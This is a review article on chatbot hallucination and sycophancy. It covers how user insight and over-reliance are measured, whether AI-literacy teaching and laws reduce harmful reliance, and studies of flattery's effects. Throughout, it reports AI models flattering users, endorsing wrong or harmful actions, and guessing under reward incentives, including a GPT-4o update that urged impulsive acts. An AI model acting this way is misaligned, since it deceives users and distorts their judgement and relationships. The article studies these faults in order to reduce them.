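# Teaching people to recognise chatbot errors and flattery: how such insight is measured and whether it reduces harmful reliance

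## What users are asked to understand, and what counts as unsafe reliance

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. Companies then train these models further to give helpful answers. People ask chatbots about school work, medical worries, legal trouble and family quarrels. Chatbots have two persistent faults, hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination is a false or invented statement presented as fact. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this is unwarranted. Schools, employers and AI companies warn users about these faults, sometimes in small print and sometimes in courses on AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and having the skill to use and check them. Whether the warnings change what people do depends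 a good deal on how one defines understanding and harm.

### Why chatbots invent things

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which a team mostly from OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of the team, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three wrong dates in three attempts. The team's later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), traces such answers to two stages of model development.

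Hallucinations begin with training a model to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model learns them well. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like and fills in a plausible date. For arbitrary facts like this, the team derived a rough lower limit: the hallucination rate after this first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Models make few such errors about capital cities because these appear many times.

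Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that guess when they are unsure.

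### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy has more to do with training chatbots to give answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it examined, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer when it matched the user's views.

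OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to the company's model GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released it partly because users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release.

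Human raters' share of the blame for chatbot sycophancy is less clear than it seemed in 2023. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only *inappropriate* agreement as sycophancy, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. In three large collections of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest when the user had a valid point. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Context also adds to sycophancy after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

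Even a weak preference among raters for agreeable answers can make a chatbot more likely to endorse false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that, at least under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs increases whenever the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. The increase is small if the model already corrects the user almost every time.

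Users can check a factual claim, such as a birthday, by looking it up. But a sycophantic answer may contain no false statement, as Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding*; it is sycophantic because it leans towards pleasing the user. Experts also disagree about where sycophancy begins. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered it a significant problem. Most recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they split over deference that shows only in a warm tone or softened criticism. People teaching users to recognise sycophancy can therefore rely on expert agreement for the obvious cases, but much less for the subtle ones.

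### Three layers of insight

Insight here means a user's understanding of chatbot errors and flattery, and it has three layers. General knowledge is knowing that chatbots make errors and flatter users. Recognition is noticing a particular error or piece of flattery during a conversation. Awareness of one's own susceptibility is knowing that one can be misled by the error or swayed by the flattery, perhaps even after noticing it.

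Users can know that chatbots make things up and still fail to recognise a specific error. Suppose a user, Marta, has completed her employer's AI training and can explain hallucination. She asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the answer cites a 21-day deadline that doesn't exist in the law where she lives. It reads like the rest of the answer, so she doesn't notice the error and copies the deadline into her letter.

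A week later she describes a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot praises her emotional maturity, and she recognises the flattery and discounts it. This time she has recognition but lacks the third layer. She doesn't notice that she has spent twenty minutes reading her own side of the story retold with approval, that she is now much surer her sister is to blame, or that she has decided to cancel the visit since she sat down.

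Both gaps are plausible. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are designing a work test in which candidates use a live AI, write in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that knowing models hallucinate "is not the same as catching a hallucination in one's own work". On the third layer, Du and colleagues cite older experiments in which flattery from a computer pleased people who knew it was insincere.

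### Trust, acceptance, influence, dependence

Researchers have measured the effect of chatbots on people in at least four ways, and often treat one as a stand-in for another.

Trust is an attitude, while acceptance is what a person does with a given answer, and either can occur without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, and may trust one highly because it agrees with them. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave hallucinations and bad mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

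Influence is the change that a conversation makes in a user's beliefs, intentions or actions, whatever the user thinks of the chatbot. To measure it, researchers need the person's view before and after, and preferably a comparison group that had a different conversation or none, because opinions also change on their own. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which between 38% and 44% of participants, depending on the version of the chatbot, moved from approving to rejecting after talking with it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence significantly predicted the final decision. A chatbot can also influence someone without giving identifiable advice, as in Marta's case, where nobody told her to cancel the visit.

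Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other people, sleep, work or judgement. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated it with habitual use, handing tasks over and a feeling that their own abilities were weakening. Some felt distress when the chatbot was unavailable. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-rated dependence rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their good and bad feelings about AI faded. The rise was small and near the bottom of the scale, but a questionnaire about attitudes would not have detected it.

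So a lesson that lowers trust in a chatbot may not change how often people accept its answers, and a user who rejects every wrong fact may still end up thinking less of a sister. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available measures, argues for treating trust, reliance and dependency separately for a similar reason.

### How to measure reliance

Relying on a chatbot is not unsafe in itself; most of us rely on things we cannot check. It becomes unsafe when the user goes along with the chatbot where it is wrong, or where going along does the user harm. For answers that are plainly right or wrong, two rates describe the matter:

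over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost 400 euros, the chatbot estimates 800, and the user settles on 700. The weight of advice is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, because the user has moved three-quarters of the way to the chatbot's estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) explains that zero means no movement and one means full adoption. Values outside that range also occur, and the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a user who starts at 790, is told 800 and settles on 750 gets a weight of −4. The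 weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) mentions. This is a serious limitation for studying sycophancy, because a chatbot that repeats the user's own figure may make the user far more certain of it, and the weight of advice cannot measure that change. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that both rates mix together. Discrimination is how well a user tells right advice from wrong. The threshold is how readily the user accepts any advice. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts (the over-reliance rate again). Then

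d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a d′ of zero means none. A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting, a positive c towards rejecting. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this convention. Peh and colleagues count catching an error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c, so it pays to check before comparing papers.

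Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten sets of decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer on average 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of roughly +0.6, which means they leaned strongly towards their own opinion. However, these figures describe people who already had an opinion, which someone asking a chatbot a question often lacks.

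### A hundred answers

Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. Three invented users deal with them as follows.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Answers misjudged | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 81 | 7 | 16 | 70% | 10% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Suspicious | 70 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 22% | 0.76 | −0.38 |
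| Discriminating | 81 | 3 | 12 | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The suspicious user has learnt that chatbots make things up and now doubts every answer a little more, so they accept two fewer wrong answers but reject eleven more right ones. Their threshold for accepting an answer has risen, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) has not changed. If a study measured only over-reliance, the lesson would look successful, because over-reliance would fall from 70% to 50%. The discriminating user has learnt something about which answers to doubt, and makes fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other.

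Suspicion can still be the right policy if the stakes are lopsided. In this example it breaks even when accepting a wrong answer is five and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one, which might well hold for the dose of a medicine. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold, which one can put as

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (loss from a needless rejection ÷ loss from a missed error)

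If 90 of 100 answers are right, and a missed error causes as much loss as a needless rejection, β is 9. The user should then reject an answer only if its warning signs are at least nine times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. If a missed error causes nine times as much loss as a needless rejection, β falls to 1.

Whether general doubt protects people depends heavily on what they do after rejecting an answer. Rejecting a right answer does harm only if the user then goes wrong or loses time, and a user who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) uses a separate category, "human error", for students who reject bad advice and then get the puzzle wrong themselves. Suppose our three users work out every rejected answer alone and succeed half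 the time. The untaught user ends with 13 wrong answers, the suspicious one with 17 or 18, and the discriminating one with 11. If they instead look up every rejected answer in a source that is always right, the totals fall to 7, 5 and 3. The suspicious user now does better than the untaught one, but needs 25 look-ups instead of 12. The suspicious user overtakes the untaught one when users get about 85% of the answers right after a rejection.

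### Three views and what divides them

Supporters of teaching users argue that people will use many chatbots over the years and can apply what they learn to each one. Supporters of changing the model reply that developers should remove a fault their own training helped create, particularly one that users tend to enjoy. A third group favours helping people at the moment of use, through prompts to check answers or warning labels (notices that the system is an AI, may be wrong, or may flatter), because people easily forget a general lesson by the time they need it.

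Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do people who do well on tests of insight behave differently? Do they notice errors and flattery in their own conversations without being told to look? If a lesson leads them to accept fewer wrong answers, are they better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only less willing to accept any answer? Does knowing about flattery weaken its influence? Does it help people who already depend on a chatbot, or who have come to share a delusion with one?

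## The case for teaching users

People who want to teach users start from the errors that developers have not managed to remove, such as the invented facts that Kalai and colleagues traced to training and scoring. How often a chatbot goes wrong depends on the question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, cite reviews in which chatbots tended to answer general health questions more accurately than questions involving a patient's history, regional guidelines or a rare disease. Users often know whether they are asking out of curiosity or to decide if a child should go to hospital tonight, while developers can only guess. Users who also know where chatbots tend to fail can judge when an answer needs checking.

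This argument changes as models improve. Under the rule from Peh and colleagues, when the share of correct answers rises from 90% to 99%, a user needs warning signs eleven times as strong to reject an answer. Few people can judge answers that finely. As errors get rarer, the case grows for teaching people which questions need a second source, however good the answer looks, rather than teaching them to look for errors in every reply.

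Users can also apply what they learn to any AI product. The same person may use ChatGPT at home, Microsoft's Copilot at work and a companion app at night, and may read AI summaries without choosing to, because Google adds them to search results in more than 100 countries. A company can fix only its own product, and a product can change from one week to the next, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Laws can bind many companies at once, but people can also download models and run them on their own computers, where no company oversees the conversation.

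Teaching users also preserves their freedom of choice. A developer who removes a behaviour removes it for everyone, including people who wanted it and could handle it. Marta might want a chatbot to take her side after the quarrel with her sister, then ask a friend who knows them both who was right. If she understands what the chatbot is doing, she can take comfort in its support without treating it as evidence that she was right. European lawmakers reason similarly. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, links AI literacy to fundamental rights and democratic control as well as to the benefits of AI.

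However, this only works if understanding gives Marta some control over the effect. If the chatbot's praise sways her just as much when she knows it is flattery, she has made an informed choice to start the conversation but has much less choice about how it affects her. This is a real possibility, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that labels warning of sycophancy lowered trust without reliably weakening the sycophancy's influence.

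### Who does the teaching

The most detailed plans are for schools. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published AI competency frameworks for students and for teachers in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission followed in May 2025 with a draft AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education. Among other things, the draft expects pupils to judge whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. This skill is essentially discrimination, though the draft does not use that term. Such frameworks set goals for teachers and curriculum writers, but whether pupils reach those goals has to be tested separately.

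AI companies also teach users. Anthropic's free course, AI Fluency, covers four main skills, including "discernment", the ability to judge the quality of an AI's work. OpenAI offers free training through OpenAI Academy. The companies have their own reasons to offer these courses, since teaching people to use chatbots well also encourages them to use chatbots more.

Ayre and colleagues estimate that one in ten Australians asked ChatGPT a health question in the first half of 2024. More than half of them had asked something that would usually call for a clinician, such as what was wrong with them or how urgently they needed care. Australian health agencies are writing AI policies, but mostly for their own staff and services, according to Ayre in *Ask your GP… or your ChatGPT*. The article calls for teaching the public urgently, and for telling people where else to take the riskier questions,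 such as a free national helpline staffed by nurses. These alternatives matter because someone who learns to distrust a chatbot's diagnosis and has nobody else to ask may not get a diagnosis at all.

### What the law requires

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and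 the preamble suggests that the Commission and member states could draw on the school framework when supporting employers.

The duty is still binding, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, classes it as an obligation of means, which requires effort rather than a result. Organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guide to the article. The regulator does advise them to keep records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It also recommends that they regularly check whether their training meets its objectives, which they choose themselves.

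Article 4 does little for most people who use chatbots. It covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors. A bank with a customer chatbot must train the employees who run it, but not the customers who use it. Marta got her course through her employer, and when she is at home asking about her deposit, she has only what she remembers from it. The article also doesn't require anyone to test whether trained staff catch errors. An employer could probably comply with a course that gives people general knowledge without ensuring that they can recognise errors.

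American states have gone about it differently, with notices addressed to users. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, an unofficial copy of the law as the state enacted it, requires these notices:

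- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial.
- If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. In long conversations it must repeat this at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break.
- The operator must tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

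Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 does not require its notices to mention invented facts or flattery. They mainly tell users that the chatbot is a machine, which most ChatGPT users already know. The notices may do more for people who have grown attached to a companion chatbot, though researchers disagree about whether such reminders help them.

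California has since moved towards restricting chatbots. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which amends the section of SB 243 that contains the main notices. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law will limit the time minors can spend with chatbots, require safety plans, and oblige operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

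New York has taken a similar path. It already required companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*). On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, calls the ban farther-reaching. The banned features include posing as a human, making emotional appeals, encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret, and producing outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

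The bill does not define flattery or sycophancy. Even experts disagree about the subtler forms, so an operator will struggle to know how gently its chatbot may tell a fourteen-year-old that an essay is weak. The attorney general can issue rules, which may settle some of these questions.

New York's S9051 forbids the behaviour and contains no duty to teach or warn. People who favour teaching can accept that for children, because the argument from free choice applies mainly to adults. But the ban also affects adults, because operators may offer the banned features only after confirming by an approved method that a user is not a minor. An adult who skips the age check may lose the features too. The ban covers nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service and for internal business use. It is also in some tension with the school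 frameworks, because if it works, pupils in New York will learn about flattery in class but get little practice at recognising it until they turn eighteen.

### A lesson about health questions

The best direct support for teaching comes from the trial by Ayre and colleagues in Australia. They made two short lessons about ChatGPT, an animation and a set of images, together with six members of the public, and aimed for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. In November and December 2024 they recruited adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education, a group more likely to have trouble with health information. They randomly assigned 619 people to the animation, the images or no lesson, and analysed 592 after removing suspect responses: 191 who saw the animation, 203 who saw the images and 198 controls. (The paper's abstract gives 205 controls, which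 does not fit the total.)

Participants rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT seven kinds of health question, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). The researchers had classed three of these as higher-risk and four as lower-risk. The lower-risk questions included learning about a condition and asking what a blood test measures.

| Average score | Animation | Images | No lesson |
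|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| – advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
| – interpreting a blood test result | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| – whether to see a doctor about symptoms | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

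The animation lowered intentions to ask the riskier questions by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a short video. The images had a little over half that effect. Neither lesson changed intentions to ask the safer questions, even though both lowered trust in ChatGPT overall. People who favour teaching hope for this pattern because participants, unlike the suspicious user in the earlier example, became warier only about asking the riskier questions.

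The lessons also seem to have reached people who might have dismissed them. In the control and image groups, people who had trusted ChatGPT more at the start were more inclined to ask it risky questions, but the animation group showed no such difference. The researchers also didn't detect a smaller effect on people with limited health literacy, although they could have missed one because there were only 103 such participants.

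The lesson worked so selectively partly because it told people which kinds of question to ask ChatGPT and which to avoid. The teaching materials, in Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What’s the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, advise against asking it to diagnose symptoms and approve of asking it to put trusted information in simpler words. Participants in the trial then rated the same kinds of question. Their ratings therefore show that they learned a rule and said they would follow it, but not that they became better at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

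That may be a good thing, because a user needs only general knowledge to follow such a rule. They can decide before typing anything and don't have to spot an error in a fluent paragraph, which is much harder. A similar rule for flattery might be to ask a chatbot for help wording a message to one's sister after an argument, but not to ask it who was right. Ayre and colleagues did not test a rule like this, and it would be harder to follow, because a request for wording can easily turn into a request for sympathy.

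Rules of this kind also go out of date. Ayre and colleagues based their messages on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and they expect the necessary skills to change as the technology advances. If a later chatbot interprets blood tests reliably, a user who still avoids asking it will lose useful help without being told that the advice is out of date. The lessons were also specific to ChatGPT, though the researchers suggest adapting them for Gemini and Copilot. Nobody in the trial had to apply the lesson to another chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether people can do so.

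The larger limitation is that the trial measured only intentions. Participants did not use ChatGPT as part of the trial, and the researchers did not observe what they asked it afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that a change in intentions may not change behaviour. Someone who rates their intention to ask about a symptom 2 out of 5 may well still ask when they have chest pain at midnight. The researchers also note that participants had to spend a set time on the lesson, which people scrolling through social media would not have to do.

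### Evidence from before chatbots

Older studies did look at decisions, but the advice came from other kinds of AI. Puppart and Aru summarise four of them, including two experiments with short texts. In 2021 Chiang and Yin warned participants that an AI model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and this significantly reduced over-reliance. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel gave university students a five-minute text on AI literacy and reported that both over-reliance and under-reliance fell. Their result is more encouraging, because mere suspicion would not have lowered both.

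The other two studies compared people with different levels of existing knowledge about AI. In one, published in 2023, Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a simulated AI or a human analyst. People who knew more about AI tended to over-rely and under-rely less. But people with a little knowledge were more inclined to over-rely than people with almost none, and over-reliance levelled off only among the most knowledgeable. This is a concern for short lessons, which give people only a little knowledge.

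In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But this figure counts agreement with both good and bad recommendations. The familiar clinicians may have been better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, or they may just have been less willing to accept any advice. Their knowledge of machine learning was also not randomly assigned, and clinicians who have it probably differ from their colleagues in age and training. The same caution applies to Horowitz and Kahn's comparison.

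All four studies recorded choices people made in a task, which is better evidence about reliance than a statement of intent, even if the tasks were artificial, but none used a chatbot. A system that labels an aircraft or recommends a drug does not write persuasive paragraphs defending its answer or agree with a user who pushes back. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust language models differently from the simulated systems of earlier experiments, which would make the older results a poor guide. When they showed 36 Estonian school students real ChatGPT answers, a short text on AI literacy did not significantly reduce how often the students accepted wrong ones.

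The trial about a chatbot measured intentions, and the older studies that measured behaviour used other systems. None of them examined flattery. To test the case for teaching directly, researchers would need to give people a lesson, wait, and then watch them use a real chatbot for something they cared about, without telling them to look out for errors.

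## The case for changing the model instead

People who would rather change the model argue that flattery can influence even users who fully understand it. If they are right, teaching users leaves much of the harm in place, and only the developer can remove it. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier also holds developers responsible, arguing that companies designed chatbots to be sycophantic for profit and that nothing in the technology makes them so.

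### One flattering conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They put 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed the users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

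The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the average rating after flattery minus the average rating after criticism.

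| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, where they knew the history and had probably already made up their minds. A single conversation still made them about 25% more certain they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

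Supporters of changing the model point to two further results. The effects persisted when the researchers controlled for participants' familiarity with AI, attitudes to it, personality and demographics. In the experiment that varied the apparent source, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much.

However, neither result shows that flattery works on people who understand it. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without learning that it flatters, or know that an AI wrote a reply without knowing that the reply is biased in their favour. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many had evidently not recognised the flattery. Those who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced, which gives some reason to teach people that chatbots are not neutral. Cheng and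 colleagues recommend AI literacy programmes about sycophancy, alongside audits of models before release.

The experiments also lacked a neutral comparison. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the other chatbot to be critical but polite. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, and the experiments cannot show whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

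### Flattery that people see through

The 2010 advertising study *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* comes closer to testing whether flattery works on people who recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of style. Readers overwhelmingly saw that the store was flattering them to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

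The flattery worked anyway. According to the university's own account (HKUST, 2010), participants who had only five seconds to answer each question about the store rated it far more favourably than those who could take as long as they liked. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

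Chan and Sengupta explain this by proposing that people hold two attitudes at once. Their abstract, reproduced in AMA's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, contrasts a considered judgement that discounts the compliment with a favourable first reaction that persists anyway. On this account, people correct for flattery fairly well while they are thinking about it, but the correction fades faster than the good feeling. If chatbot flattery works the same way, Marta may discount the praise for her emotional maturity on Tuesday and still feel its effect on Saturday, when she decides whether to visit her sister.

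This evidence is at best suggestive about chatbots. One of the studies used just 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, and liking a shop is very different from believing that one's sister is to blame. The researchers also found a remedy on the user's side. People who wrote about one of their good qualities before reading the leaflet responded less to the flattery, while people who wrote about something they wanted to change responded more. People who turn to a chatbot after a quarrel may well be in a state of mind closer to the second group's.

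### How a rational user can come to believe something false

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether better reasoning would protect people from flattery. The model's user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The researchers asked whether such a user could still enter a delusional spiral, in which a long conversation with a chatbot leads to near-certainty about something false.

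Suppose that Marta is this ideal user and wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. Marta voices an opinion. The chance that she says vaccines are dangerous equals her current belief that they are.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
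3. With probability π, the bot flatters her by making whichever claim best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Marta updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The bot has no wish to persuade her of anything in particular. It only validates whatever she said last.

At first Marta knows nothing about flattery and takes every reply as an honest report. If vaccines were dangerous, an honest report would point that way with probability 3/5; since they are safe, the probability is 2/5. So when the bot's first reply suggests danger, her belief that vaccines are dangerous becomes

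(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Another reply like it raises her belief in the danger to 0.69. Each confirming reply multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and each contradicting reply divides them by 1.5, so only the net number of confirmations (confirmations minus contradictions) matters. Eleven net confirmations give odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. Twelve give about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is above the 99% threshold the researchers use to define a catastrophic spiral.

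An honest bot will rarely take Marta that far, because 60% of its replies point to the truth. The chance that replies supporting the falsehood ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A flattering bot is more dangerous because its replies depend on what she already believes. The table below gives the chance that the flattering bot's next reply supports the falsehood when π is 0.8. For comparison, it includes a bot that invents claims at random as often as the flattering bot flatters.

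| Marta's belief in the falsehood | Honest bot | Randomly inventing bot | Flattering bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| 90% | 40% | 48% | 80% |

When Marta is 50% confident in the falsehood, the flattering bot is no worse than the one that invents things at random. But one reply in favour of the falsehood raises her confidence to 60%. She is then more likely to voice it again, and the bot will probably confirm it again. If the first replies happen to favour the truth, the same process moves her towards the truth. The bot therefore pushes people towards whichever view they happen to lean towards first.

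Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The share that ended in a spiral was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 than with an honest bot, and it rose with π to one half at π = 1, where the bot never reports honestly. Bots that made things up at random also caused spirals, but flattery caused more at every value of π above zero.

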